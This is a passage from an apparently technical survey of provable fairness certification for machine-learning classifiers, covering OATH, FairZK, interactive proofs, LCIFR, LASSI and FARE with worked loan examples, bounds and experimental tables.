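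The first phase has the same weakness as Confidential-PROFITT, because the bank chooses the calibration data. An auditor could supply the data instead, but a dishonest auditor could rig the test. Luck and colleagues point out that OATH can fall back on its guarantee about clients' applications, which the bank does not choose.

The NeurIPS version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), puts this guarantee first. It uses the term "online fairness certificate" for a proof about the data a company receives while its model is in use. It describes the sampling as "cut-and-choose", a type of protocol in which one party prepares many items and the other picks which ones to inspect.

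### Why checking a sample is enough

One false record barely changes a group's approval rate, so a bank that wants to hide a large gap has to falsify many records. A random sample is then likely to include at least one of them.

Suppose a bank has served 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and approved 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The gap in approval rates is 0.20, which exceeds the limit of 0.15. To pass, the bank could falsely record 500 of the women's refusals as approvals, which is 5% of the women's records. If the auditor checks 100 of the women's records at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

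A theorem in *OATH* gives a general limit. If the bank's cheating changes the measured gap by ε, then

Pr(the bank escapes) ≤ (1 − ε/2)^ν.

The ε/2 appears because the bank can divide the false records between the two groups, which leaves at least one group with a false share of ε/2 or more. The table shows the limit for several sample sizes.

| Change in the gap | 500 checks per group | 1,000 checks per group | 3,800 checks per group |
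|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.0000005% |
| 0.005 | 29% | 8% | 0.007% |
| 0.0025 | 53% | 29% | 0.9% |

The experiments used 3,800 checks per group, or 7,600 in total. The number does not depend on how many people the bank has served, so the work per person falls as the bank serves more people. Small lies can still go undetected, but they change the measured gap less. An auditor who wants a true gap of at most 0.15 could set θ at 0.14 and choose enough checks to catch any lie that changes the gap by 0.01.

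The proof of this theorem has a gap when the groups differ in size. It treats a false group label like a false decision, but changing the label also moves the record into the other group's sample. Suppose the bank had 980,000 majority applicants and 20,000 minority applicants, and approved 30% of the minority. Relabelling 645 refused minority applicants as majority raises the minority's recorded approval rate to 31%. Those records make up 0.066% of the majority's file, so 3,800 checks would miss them all about 8% of the time, while the theorem gives a chance of about five in a billion.

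*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of OATH in which clients also commit to their protected attribute and the audit validates its value. If the bank has to prove that the group in every record, not just the sampled ones, matches the client's commitment, it can no longer relabel people.

Sampling is less reliable for auditing individual fairness, because a single false record can hide a violation. If a bank falsifies one record out of a million and the auditor checks 7,600, the auditor will miss it more than 99% of the time. This problem affects the work of Rathi and colleagues, who extend OATH's audit to individual fairness. One of their tests compares every pair of clients, about 500 billion pairs for a million clients, and requires the same decision whenever their unprotected features are close enough. Another test also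 gives the model a copy of each application with the protected attribute changed, which needs only one comparison per client but doubles the number of answers.

### What OATH costs

The service phase took 0.22 to 0.25 seconds per application in every experiment, so applicants hardly notice the extra work. For logistic regression, the certification phase took between 10 seconds and 2.6 minutes, and the audit took about 83 minutes, most of it spent on matching records to hashes rather than on the model's calculations. For a small neural network with layers of 20, 10 and 2 neurons, certification took 4 to 83 minutes and the audit took 93 to 123 minutes.

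The table gives the total computing time for a million applications. The baseline for the smallest network is FairProof. For the other three, the baseline is a Mystique proof of every answer, and the OATH times are estimates.

| Network | Parameters | Baseline | OATH | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small layers | 130 | 10 years | 3 days | 1,343 times |
| LeNet-5 | 62,000 | 68 days | 4 days | 17 times |
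| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 10.6 years | 73 days | 52 times |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 million | 17 years | 116 days | 53 times |

The 1,343-fold speed-up compares two different guarantees, a separate certificate for each applicant and a single certificate about group rates. The comparisons with Mystique better show the benefit of sampling. In these, OATH proves 7,600 sampled answers and 10,358 calibration answers instead of a million, which is 56 times fewer. This explains why OATH is just over 50 times faster on the two largest networks. For LeNet-5, proofs are so fast that the service phase, at 0.23 seconds per application, takes up most of the total time.

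This reduction in work depends on the model answering many queries. A bank with only 10,000 applicants would have to prove most of its answers to use the same sample size.

### How FairZK bounds unfairness from the weights

FairZK replaces the records with two aggregate figures for each feature i:

- δᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages.
- Δᵢ is the furthest that anyone's value lies from their own group's average.

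Logistic regression multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score z. It then turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Zhang and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ ¼ |w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ| + ½ (|w₁|Δ₁ + … + |wₙ|Δₙ).

The ¼ is the sigmoid's steepest slope. The first sum is the difference between the groups' average scores, so the first term limits how far apart the probabilities at those averages can be. The second term accounts for people whose scores differ from their group's average. It is conservative because it allows for everyone being as far from the average as the most extreme person.

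Suppose a model's only feature is income, measured in standard deviations, with a weight of 1. The groups' averages differ by 0.4, and nobody's income is more than 3 from their group's average. The bound is then ¼ × 0.4 + ½ × 3 = 1.6, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. If incomes in both groups are distributed the same way around their averages, the true gap is at most 0.1.

A deep network repeats this calculation for each layer. Write Wₗ for the table of weights leading into layer l, Dₗ for the bound on the difference between the groups' average outputs there, and Rₗ for the list of the largest deviations in each neuron's score. Then

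Dₗ = L‖Wₗ‖Dₗ₋₁ + 2L‖Rₗ‖, and Rₗ = L|Wₗ|Rₗ₋₁.

L is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU and ¼ for the sigmoid. ‖Wₗ‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a list of numbers. ‖Rₗ‖ is the length of the list Rₗ (the square root of the sum of its squares), and |Wₗ| is Wₗ with each weight replaced by its absolute value. The calculation starts with D₀, the length of the list of δᵢ, and R₁ = |W₁|Δ. The value of D at the last layer bounds the gap.

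The bound assumes the worst case at every layer, and these worst cases multiply. With ReLU, four layers that each have a spectral norm of 3 give a bound of 81 times the original difference between the groups, even if the real network makes the groups more alike.

### A bound too loose to certify fairness

Zhang and colleagues trained three logistic regression models and three neural networks on each of three datasets. The table shows the results on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute.

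| Model | Accuracy | Measured gap | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 83.2% | 0.192 | 10.32 |
| Logistic regression, fairer | 82.2% | 0.074 | 8.87 |
| Logistic regression, fairest | 78.8% | 0.048 | 1.17 |
| Neural network, least fair | 80.5% | 0.138 | 98.37 |
| Neural network, fairer | 78.8% | 0.095 | 56.99 |
| Neural network, fairest | 79.7% | 0.007 | 54.79 |

All 18 bounds in the experiments are above 1, so none of them limits the gap. On German Credit, the largest bound for a neural network is 2,022. FairZK's bounds are still much tighter than those from the earlier method it builds on, which gives 113,215 for the same network.

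Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using the bound as a score for comparing models with the same structure and the same aggregates. In their experiments, models with lower scores always had smaller gaps within each set of three models. But they trained the fairer models with methods inspired by the terms in the bound, such as limiting spectral norms, so some of this agreement follows from how the models were trained. The score is also a poor guide to the size of the gap. Between the last two networks in the table, the gap falls by 93% and the score by only 4%.

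Better arithmetic alone would not make this certificate useful. The same formula also limits the gap between the predicted probabilities of any two people in the data, because their scores can differ by at most the difference between the group averages plus the two largest deviations. So a model with a proved bound of 0.05 would have to give everyone in the data nearly the same probability.

The bound limits the difference between the groups' average probabilities. As with Benussi and colleagues' bound, a small difference can still lead to unequal decisions. If every man has a 51% chance of repaying and every woman 49%, the averages differ by only 0.02, but a threshold of 50% accepts all the men and none of the women.

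An owner could exploit this by dividing all the weights of a logistic regression model by 100. No score would change sign, so every decision at a 50% threshold would stay the same, but the bound would fall to a hundredth of its value. For the ordinary Adult model, it would drop from 10.32 to 0.10. A small bound is therefore weak evidence of fairness, even if the zero-knowledge proof is valid.

### Proving the bound for 47 million parameters

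The spectral norm is the hardest part of the bound to prove. It is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix product of W and its transpose. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. In FairZK, the model owner calculates all the eigenvalues and their directions outside the proof, commits to them, and proves that together they reproduce that product.

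The owner must also prove that the directions are perpendicular to each other. Otherwise it could submit one small eigenvalue several times and leave out the largest. The checks allow small errors because the proof system rounds numbers. For an F × F matrix, the time to generate the proof grows with F² instead of F³.

Zhang and colleagues generated proofs on a laptop in 3 to 6 milliseconds for logistic regression and in under half a second for the networks in their fairness experiments. They trained their largest network, with seven layers and 47.3 million parameters, on Adult only to test the system's speed, and it is far bigger than the task requires. Its 1.2 GB proof took 343 seconds to generate and 16 seconds to check.

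Zhang and colleagues estimate that FairZK is four orders of magnitude faster than OATH at this scale, based on 343 seconds for FairZK and an estimated 115 days for OATH with a million applications. However, the two systems used different proof technology. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt OATH's 7,600 proofs with their own technology, FairZK was about 12 times faster on the Adult network and 321 times faster for logistic regression on Adult.

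### Past decisions or stated aggregates

OATH's certificate describes decisions a bank has already made, so it comes too late for anyone the bank has treated unfairly, although the certification phase gives some evidence in advance. FairZK's bound is available before the first customer applies. It holds for any data with the group averages and extreme values used in the proof, so it could in principle cover future applicants, but only if their data match those figures.

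OATH's result can also extend to future applicants if they come from the same population, because the bank commits to its model before the applications arrive, so they work like a held-out sample. With 500,000 applicants in each group, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.004 at 95% confidence, plus any error from cheating that escaped the audit.

| | OATH | FairZK |
|---|---|---|
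| What the proof limits | gap in actual decisions | gap in average predicted probability |
| Data covered | applications served so far | any data with the stated aggregates |
| Role of chance | cheating may escape the sample | none in the bound itself |
| Models | any score-based classifier with a proof of its calculations | logistic regression and fully connected networks |
| During service | applicants send hashes to an auditor | nothing needed for the bound |
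| Informative result | yes | not in any published experiment |

Neither system can prove that people's group labels are true. In OATH, the owner supplies the labels in the calibration data, and applicants report their own group. OATH assumes that applicants tell the truth, although they may have a reason to lie if the other group has a lower threshold. It leaves enforcement to outside mechanisms, such as legal penalties for false loan applications. OATH also assumes that the bank cannot invent fake clients or collude with the auditor.

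With FairZK, whoever calculates the aggregates needs the group labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest using national statistics from the US Census Bureau. These often include averages by sex or race, but the largest deviations are harder to obtain, and a single billionaire could greatly inflate the figure for income. A bank's applicants may also differ from the national population. Alternatively, a third party can calculate the aggregates from a private dataset and prove in zero knowledge that the arithmetic is correct. The bank then never sees the data, but the proof still relies on the third party's labels.

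OATH also includes an audit for equalized odds, but demographic parity is much easier to certify during service because it does not require true outcomes.

### Interactive proofs that reduce the auditor's work

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) examines how little work an auditor needs to do when an untrusted model owner does most of it. Its protocols reduce the number of times the auditor has to run the model and evaluate its output. They do not hide anything by themselves, since both sides can query the model.

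The precision of the audit, g, is the difference between the largest error it should accept and the smallest it should reject. Without help, an auditor needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/g². In the simplest protocol, the auditor collects that many records, the owner evaluates them all, and the auditor checks a number of the results proportional to 1/g. As with OATH, sampling works because the owner must falsify a share g of the results to change a rate by g.

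For example, estimating an approval rate to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 records under Hoeffding's inequality. If the owner falsified 1% of the results, checking 300 of them would expose the falsification 95% of the time. The auditor therefore checks 300 records instead of 18,400, but the total error could reach 0.02, half from sampling and half from undetected falsification.

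The same idea could reduce the computation in OATH's certification phase. OATH proves every calibration answer, and these proofs make up more than half of the total in the ResNet estimates. The bank could instead commit to all the answers and prove a random sample of them, as it does in the audit phase.

However, the auditor still has to find the 18,400 people. Couteau and colleagues prove that, for a real population, no amount of interaction with the owner can reduce the number of fresh records below the order of 1/g², except when the rates are close to 0 or 1. The interaction therefore saves a lot of work when a human expert has to judge each output, but little for a loan classifier, which takes almost no time to run. Demographic parity also requires four rates: each group's share of the population, and the share of the population that belongs to each group and gets a favourable decision.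 The auditor must estimate each rate more precisely when a group is small, which takes more records.

With artificial records, the auditor doesn't have to find people. If a public program generates the records, the auditor needs to generate only a number proportional to 1/g. The owner and auditors can also agree to let a lottery draw determine the records, with the draw held after the owner has fixed the model. The owner then evaluates those records once, and any number of auditors can check the results. The lottery serves the same purpose as the coin tossing in AudiFair, from Masserova and colleagues. Couteau and colleagues prove theorems about how the required resources grow, but they don't provide an implementation.

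As with FairSquare, the certificate then covers only the artificial population, and any mismatch with the real population can cause the largest errors for small groups. If the statistical distance between the two populations is 0.01, the overall approval rate can be wrong by at most 0.01. For a group that makes up 10% of the artificial records, Couteau and colleagues' formula allows an error of up to 0.22 in the group's approval rate.

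## LCIFR: a certificate completed by whoever trains the classifier

A credit bureau may supply the same records to many banks, each of which trains its own classifier. To prove individual fairness on its own, each bank would need the original records and the similarity relation. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) divide the work among three parties. A data regulator, such as a government authority, oversees fairness. A data producer, such as the credit bureau, uses an encoder to turn each person's record into a new record, called a representation, and releases only the representations. A data consumer, such as a bank, trains a classifier on them.

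Their guarantee of individual fairness concerns random pairs of people. Suppose a decision rule is individually fair on the original records, and the encoder moves at most 1% of people by more than a set distance. When a bank applies that rule to the representations, the rule violates a slightly loosened version of the fairness condition for at most 2% of pairs. An applicant cannot tell whether they belong to one of those pairs, and the bank may prefer another rule.

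*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) presents LCIFR, which keeps the three roles but gives a deterministic certificate for one particular person. The producer proves one half of the certificate and the consumer proves the other.

### How the two proofs combine

The regulator writes the similarity relation as a logical formula, which can join conditions on numerical and categorical features with "and", "or" and "not". One example is "every categorical feature except race is the same, and no numerical feature differs by more than 0.3 standard deviations".

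Write f for the encoder, h for the consumer's classifier and S(x) for everyone similar to person x. The decision about x is h(f(x)), and its certificate takes three steps:

1. The producer calculates the representation z = f(x) and the radius ε = max ‖f(x′) − z‖∞ over all x′ in S(x). The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest difference in any single coordinate.
2. The producer gives z and ε to the consumer.
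3. The consumer proves that h(z′) = h(z) for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖∞ ≤ ε.

Step 1 places the representation of anyone similar to x within ε of z, and step 3 shows that the classifier gives everything in that region the same label. Therefore h(f(x′)) = h(f(x)) for every x′ in S(x), so the encoder and classifier together are individually fair on x.

Both parties use mixed-integer linear programs, as Benussi and colleagues do. The producer solves one for each coordinate of the representation and keeps the largest result. The consumer's part is an ordinary robustness proof, so any robustness verifier can be used.

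The consumer doesn't need the original record or the formula, because they affect step 3 only through z and ε. The producer, however, has to calculate a new z and ε for every new applicant, so releasing the data once is not enough.

The published theorem refers to the person's true label, but its proof correctly uses the label that the model predicts.

### One representation, three banks

Suppose a person's representation is their income divided by $10,000, plus 0.1 for men. Two people count as similar if their incomes are within $2,000, whatever their sex. A woman who earns $34,000 has the representation 3.4. Similar women range from 3.2 to 3.6 and similar men from 3.3 to 3.7, so the radius is 0.3. Each bank receives 3.4 and 0.3 and has to check the interval from 3.1 to 3.7.

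| Bank | Approves if z is at least | Proof | Decisions about similar people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | succeeds | all approved |
| B | 3.5 | fails | some approved, some refused |
| C | 3.15 | fails | all approved |

Bank B refuses this woman but would approve a man with the same income, whose representation is 3.5. Bank C treats all similar people alike, but its proof fails because the interval also contains values from 3.1 to 3.2, and none of these people has a representation in that range. The combined method is therefore sound but incomplete, even though both parties solve their own problems exactly.

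The example also shows that the method does not keep records secret. A bank that knows the encoder can work out that the applicant is either a woman earning $34,000 or a man earning $33,000.

### Training the encoder

An encoder that places similar people far apart would give large radii, and few classifiers would pass. LCIFR therefore sets a target distance δ and penalizes the encoder by

max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖∞ − δ)

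for similar people x and x′. In each round, the program searches for the similar person with the largest penalty and then adjusts the encoder to reduce it. The search moves in small steps, which is awkward for categories, so it temporarily allows mixtures such as 30% one race and 70% another. The proof itself uses only real categories.

Mapping everybody to the same point would remove the penalty and make the data useless. The producer therefore trains a provisional classifier alongside the encoder and minimizes

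classification loss + γ × fairness penalty.

On the Crime dataset, certification succeeded much more often when γ was raised to 10, and accuracy stayed roughly constant. At higher values, the classifier defaulted to predicting the most common label. Training aims for δ but may miss it for some people, so the certificate uses the radius ε that the producer calculates for each person afterwards.

### What LCIFR certified

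Ruoss and colleagues played all three roles themselves. They used the five datasets that Ranzato and colleagues later used to test trees, plus Law School, which contains application records from 25 law schools and is used to predict who will pass the bar exam. The encoder usually had one hidden layer of 20 neurons and produced a representation of 20 numbers. The consumer used logistic regression.

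LCIFR uses the similarity relations that Ranzato and colleagues reused, except that CAT + NOISE in LCIFR lets numbers and protected categories differ at the same time. Another relation, used only for Law School, ranks students by grades within two groups, white students and all others. Students from different groups count as similar if their ranks differ by less than 24, even if their grades are far apart.

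The table gives test-set percentages under CAT + NOISE. "Ordinary" means the same set-up with γ = 0.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary / LCIFR | Balanced accuracy: ordinary / LCIFR | Certified: ordinary / LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3 / 81.3 | 74.7 / 70.8 | 47.5 / 97.6 |
| COMPAS | 65.6 / 63.7 | 64.9 / 62.5 | 30.9 / 75.6 |
| Crime | 84.4 / 81.5 | 84.4 / 81.7 | 6.2 / 63.3 |
| German Credit | 76.0 / 70.0 | 69.2 / 49.8 | 68.0 / 95.5 |
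| Health | 80.7 / 80.7 | 77.2 / 76.5 | 24.7 / 97.3 |
| Law School | 84.4 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 75.5 | 11.6 / 28.9 |

The paper reports an increase of "up to 72.6%" in certified individuals. The figure is in percentage points and comes from the Health dataset, where the certified share almost quadruples, from 24.7% to 97.3%. This is also the best result in the table, because accuracy does not fall.

The German Credit result has little practical value because LCIFR's balanced accuracy, 49.8%, is no better than guessing. Calling every customer a good risk would be right for 71% of the test set, compared with LCIFR's 70%. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the low certified share on Law School to their choice of a small γ, 0.1, which enforces fairness only weakly.

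Under CAT, which treats people as similar if they differ only in protected categories, LCIFR certified everyone in four of the test sets, 99.8% of people in Health and 51.1% in Law School. Accuracy never fell by more than half a point. As with trees, discarding the protected category is enough to pass, even if proxies remain, because similar people then have identical representations. This makes ε 0, so every classifier passes.

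Certification took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average. A larger encoder, with 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs, took 31.9 seconds per person on Adult under NOISE and certified 92.6%. A looser calculation took 1.13 seconds and still certified 91.4%.

Ruoss and colleagues certified 51.1% of people in the Law School dataset with LCIFR and 25.6% with ordinary training. Zhang and Sun report the same percentages as the shares of people treated fairly, and conclude that LCIFR left 2,191 people with unfair treatment. They may have counted failed proofs as unfair decisions. If so, their finding that changing the recorded sex altered 74% of predictions after ordinary training is also unreliable, and the true share could be much lower.

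### Reusing a representation for new tasks

A producer often does not know what consumers will want to predict. In another experiment on Health, Ruoss and colleagues also trained the encoder to preserve enough information to reconstruct the original features. They then used the same representation to predict the Charlson index and each of five groups of medical conditions. They did not use the five condition labels to train the encoder.

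| Task | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSC2A3 | 73.7% | 70.8% | 86.1% |
| METAB3 | 75.4% | 68.5% | 93.6% |
| ARTHSPIN | 75.4% | 66.0% | 93.7% |
| Charlson index | 73.8% | 63.9% | 96.9% |
| NEUMENT | 73.8% | 58.9% | 97.1% |
| RESPR4 | 72.4% | 56.0% | 98.4% |

The producer's proofs worked unchanged for all six tasks, which is the main practical advantage of dividing the certificate between the producer and whoever trains the classifier. The certified shares are less impressive than they look, because they rise as balanced accuracy falls. As with trees, a classifier that gives nearly everyone the same label is easy to certify. For RESPR4, predicting that nobody has the condition would be 72.5% accurate, slightly better than the trained classifier.

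### LASSI: similar faces instead of similar records

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev et al., 2021) uses a generative model to define which images are similar, because no simple formula describes how the pixels of a photograph would change if the person had a different skin tone. Its method, LASSI, relies on Glow, a model that converts an image into a list of numbers and back. Moving the list in one direction changes a chosen attribute, such as skin tone, and ideally little else. LASSI treats images as similar to a photograph if their lists lie on a short line segment through the photograph's list in that direction.

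The exact programs of LCIFR are too slow for networks that process images, so both parties use random noise. The consumer applies randomized smoothing: it adds noise to the representation many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, the smoothed decision cannot change within a distance of

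σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 90% the distance is 1.28σ, and for p = 99% it is 2.33σ.

The producer uses a related technique called center smoothing, which encodes many noisy versions of the image, releases a point near the center of the results, and bounds how far that point could move for any similar image. If the bound is smaller than the consumer's distance, all the similar images get the same label. With a bound of 1.5σ, for example, the proof fails at p = 90% and succeeds at p = 99%.

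Neither party can try every possible noise value, so both estimate their bounds from samples and may be wrong. If the producer's bound fails with probability at most α₁ and the consumer's with probability at most α₂, the certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α₁ − α₂. In the experiments, this minimum was 98.9%. The probability is over the random noise, so someone who runs the procedure on 1,000 photographs should expect at most about 11 false certificates, whereas LCIFR's certificates have no such error rate.

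Merk, Mendsuren and colleagues, in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the experiments on small photographs of celebrities. They confirmed that LASSI greatly increases the certified share with little loss of accuracy, even when the producer does not know the consumer's task. They also tried new combinations of attributes and tasks. The certified share stayed low in two of these, where the task was to predict the label "attractive" and similar people could differ in being "bald" or "chubby".

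Merk and colleagues suggest that the label may depend strongly on the attribute, or that Glow may produce corrupted images when it changes that attribute. The second explanation would also undermine successful certificates, because LASSI's proof is about the images Glow generates, and it covers the wrong comparisons if those images are not realistic variations of a person.

### When the consumer does not cooperate

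The producer's half of the certificate holds for any classifier a consumer trains, but the consumer's half is not guaranteed to succeed at any radius above 0. Each new classifier needs a separate proof for each person.

LCIFR expects consumers to use robust training, which penalizes a classifier if its label changes within δ of a training record. A consumer can fail simply by not bothering to do this. Robust training makes little difference with logistic regression, where it raised the certified share by at most about 7 points. But without robust training, a network with two hidden layers trained on Health got certificates for only 34% of people. Robust training raised this to 70.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Logistic regression reached 97.3% under the same relation and γ.

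A hostile consumer can do far worse, even when the radius is small. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is 0 for women and 0.01 for men, and similar people have the same values everywhere else. The radius is 0.01, but a bank that approves everyone above 0.005 in that coordinate accepts all the men and refuses all the women. Shrinking the difference to 0.0001 would not help, because the bank could lower its threshold. A small radius makes fair classifiers easier to certify, but it does not remove the information needed to discriminate.

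All the bank's proofs would fail, so a regulator who demanded them would notice. The regulator would also have to check that the bank uses the classifier it certified. PANDA's robustness proofs have the same form as the consumer's half, so a zero-knowledge version could in principle allow this check without revealing the classifier.

A dishonest producer is harder to detect, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that their approach fails in that case. If the credit bureau reported a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.3, Bank B would check only the values from 3.35 to 3.45. It would refuse all of them, so its proof would succeed. The bank could not notice the error without the record and the formula.

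The method therefore suits parties who already want to comply. Ruoss and colleagues give the example of a company whose teams build different models from the same data. The company sets the formula and collects certificates from every team. When anyone can download the data, the producer needs a bound that holds without the consumer's help. Jovanović and colleagues provide such a bound for group fairness.

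## FARE and FRG: bounding the unfairness of any classifier trained on released data

A fairness proof for one classifier does not cover others trained on the same data. If one bank proves that its decision tree has a demographic parity gap of at most 0.05, another bank can still use the same records to train a tree that rejects every female applicant. A credit bureau that wants a guarantee for every classifier trained on the data it releases, including those of banks that intend to discriminate, has to limit what the data reveal about group membership.

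A guarantee for a single classifier does carry over to later classifiers in one case, when they see only the first classifier's output. Suppose the bureau releases only the yes-or-no output of a classifier with a gap of at most 0.05. A bank that sees nothing else can approve everybody, approve nobody, follow the output or reverse it. The first two rules have a gap of 0, and the other two have the same gap as the original classifier. Choosing among these rules at random cannot make the gap larger.

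Whoever receives a classifier's scores can introduce a gap that its decisions didn't have. In the FairZK example, every man scores 51% and every woman 49%. A classifier that approves everyone above 40% has no gap, but a bank that receives the scores can raise the threshold to 50% and accept only the men.

### From guessing the group to a bound on every gap

Someone who sees only a person's representation can try to guess which of two groups the person belongs to. As with labels, the balanced accuracy of these guesses is the average of the accuracies in the two groups.

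Any classifier g can act as a guesser if "approve" means "group 1" and "refuse" means "group 0". If it approves a share a₀ of group 0 and a₁ of group 1, its balanced accuracy is

BA(g) = ½ [(1 − a₀) + a₁], which rearranges to a₁ − a₀ = 2 × BA(g) − 1.

If the classifier favours group 0 instead, swapping the two meanings gives a₀ − a₁ in the same way. The gap therefore always equals 2 × BA − 1 for one of the two readings. No reading can beat the best possible guesser h*, so for every classifier g,

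demographic parity gap of g ≤ 2 × BA(h*) − 1.

For example, suppose an encoder can produce only three representations, or cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Men | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The best guess is "woman" in cell 1 and "man" in cell 3. Cell 2 holds equal shares of women and men, so either guess is equally good there. With "woman" in cell 2, the guesser is right about 80% of women and 40% of men, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.6 and a bound of 0.2. A bank that approves only the people in cell 3 accepts 20% of women and 40% of men, a gap that exactly matches the bound. Of the eight ways to approve or refuse whole cells, four have a gap of 0.2 and four have no gap.

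This bound depends on how accurately someone could guess a person's group from the representation, regardless of how far apart it places the groups. In the LCIFR example, one coordinate is 0 for women and 0.01 for men, so the best guesser is always right and the bound is 1.

Jovanović and colleagues take the inequality from earlier papers. It is hard to calculate because a neural encoder can produce infinitely many representations, and nobody can work out how common each one is in each group. Earlier methods trained a second network, the adversary, to guess the group, and used its balanced accuracy as an estimate. But a trained adversary may be less accurate than the best possible one, which makes the estimate too low.

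### How FARE builds the cells

FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders) avoids the problem by allowing only a limited number of representations. Its encoder is a decision tree that gives everyone in the same leaf the same representation. Each representation contains the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature among the training records in that leaf. The bank receives data in a familiar format, but a tree with 50 leaves produces at most 50 different records.

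Splits that separate the labels often separate the groups too, so FARE minimizes

(1 − γ) × (impurity of the labels) + γ × (0.5 − impurity of the groups),

averaged over the two branches according to their size. Impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one label or one group. The second term is smallest when both branches keep the mix of groups they started with. The table applies the rule to the two splits from the Confidential-PROFITT example.

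| First split | Impurity of labels | Impurity of groups | Score if γ = 0 | Score if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works part-time | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.250 |
| Income at most $30,000 | 0.418 | 0.491 | 0.418 | 0.214 |

The tree splits on part-time work when γ = 0 and on income once γ exceeds about 0.29. Confidential-PROFITT rejects any split that reveals too much about the group, but FARE can accept such a split if it predicts the label well enough.

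FARE also changes how trees handle categories. With one-hot encoding, a split can separate only one category from the rest, so grouping occupations sensibly would take many splits and leaves. FARE instead puts the categories in order and cuts the list in two, trying several orders that take account of both the labels and the groups.

The certificate does not depend on these choices, because the statistical procedure works for every encoder with finitely many outputs. Jovanović and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, which groups similar records without regard to fairness. They could certify the result, but both the measured gaps and the certified limits were much worse.

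### Three confidence bounds

A producer has only a sample, so it doesn't know the true shares in the cells. FARE rewrites the best guesser's balanced accuracy in terms of quantities it can bound:

BA(h*) = the sum, over all cells, of (share of people in the cell) × max(q₀ / 2r₀, q₁ / 2r₁),

where r₀ and r₁ are the groups' shares of the whole population and q₀ and q₁ are their shares of the cell. It then calculates three confidence bounds:

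1. The training set gives bounds on r₀ and r₁. Reusing the training records is safe here, because the size of a group does not depend on the tree.
2. A validation set, which played no part in training the tree, gives an upper bound on the second factor for every cell.
3. The test set gives an upper bound on the average of these figures over the population, through Hoeffding's inequality.

The first two steps use the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a rate. Jovanović and colleagues allow an error probability of 0.005 for the first step, 0.04 for the second (divided among the cells) and 0.005 for the third. These add up to 0.05, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence.

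The next table shows the effect of sample size in the three-cell example, assuming the groups are equally large and the observed shares match the true ones.

| Records in each of the three sets | Certified limit | True worst gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

More cells preserve more information about each person, but fewer people fall in each cell, so the second bound gets looser. Jovanović and colleagues measured this trade-off on Californian census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and always predicting the more common label is right about 64% of the time. The measured gap comes from an ordinary neural network trained on the representations.

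| Emphasis in training | Maximum cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Balanced | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

The results in the first three rows are strong. A limit of 0.067 rules out serious discrimination by anyone who uses only these data, and the network is still 78.6% accurate. In the last row, the limit is five times the measured gap. Some of that difference comes from sampling error, and the rest from how much more unfair than the network a bank could be if it tried.

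In the main experiments, the most accurate classifiers trained on FARE's representations were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than those trained on the original records. FARE took three seconds on the Californian data, while four competing methods took between 19 minutes and an hour.

### Ordinary and hostile classifiers on the Health data

On the Health dataset, the protected attribute was whether a patient was over 60. Jovanović and colleagues picked one representation on which a neural network was 79.3% accurate, with a measured gap of 26.2% and a certified limit of 39.1%. They then trained 24 other classifiers on it, including random forests, decision trees and logistic regression. They trained half to predict the label and half to be as unfair as possible. Some were clearly more unfair than the original network, but all had gaps below 39.1%.

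The experiment mainly illustrates the guarantee rather than testing it, because with finitely many cells the producer can find the most unfair classifier for the test data directly, by approving every cell that is more common in one group than in the other. The experiment does show that the first network's gap was a poor guide to how unfair other classifiers would be, even those trained only for accuracy.

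A limit of 39.1% is also weak protection. It would allow a classifier to accept 70% of one group and 31% of the other.

Jovanović and colleagues often got looser certificates when they used representations for tasks the encoder wasn't trained on. They produced many representations of the Health data and tested them on five groups of medical conditions. For each group, the table shows the most accurate result with a measured gap of at most 0.20 and the most accurate with a gap of at most 0.05, each followed by its certified limit.

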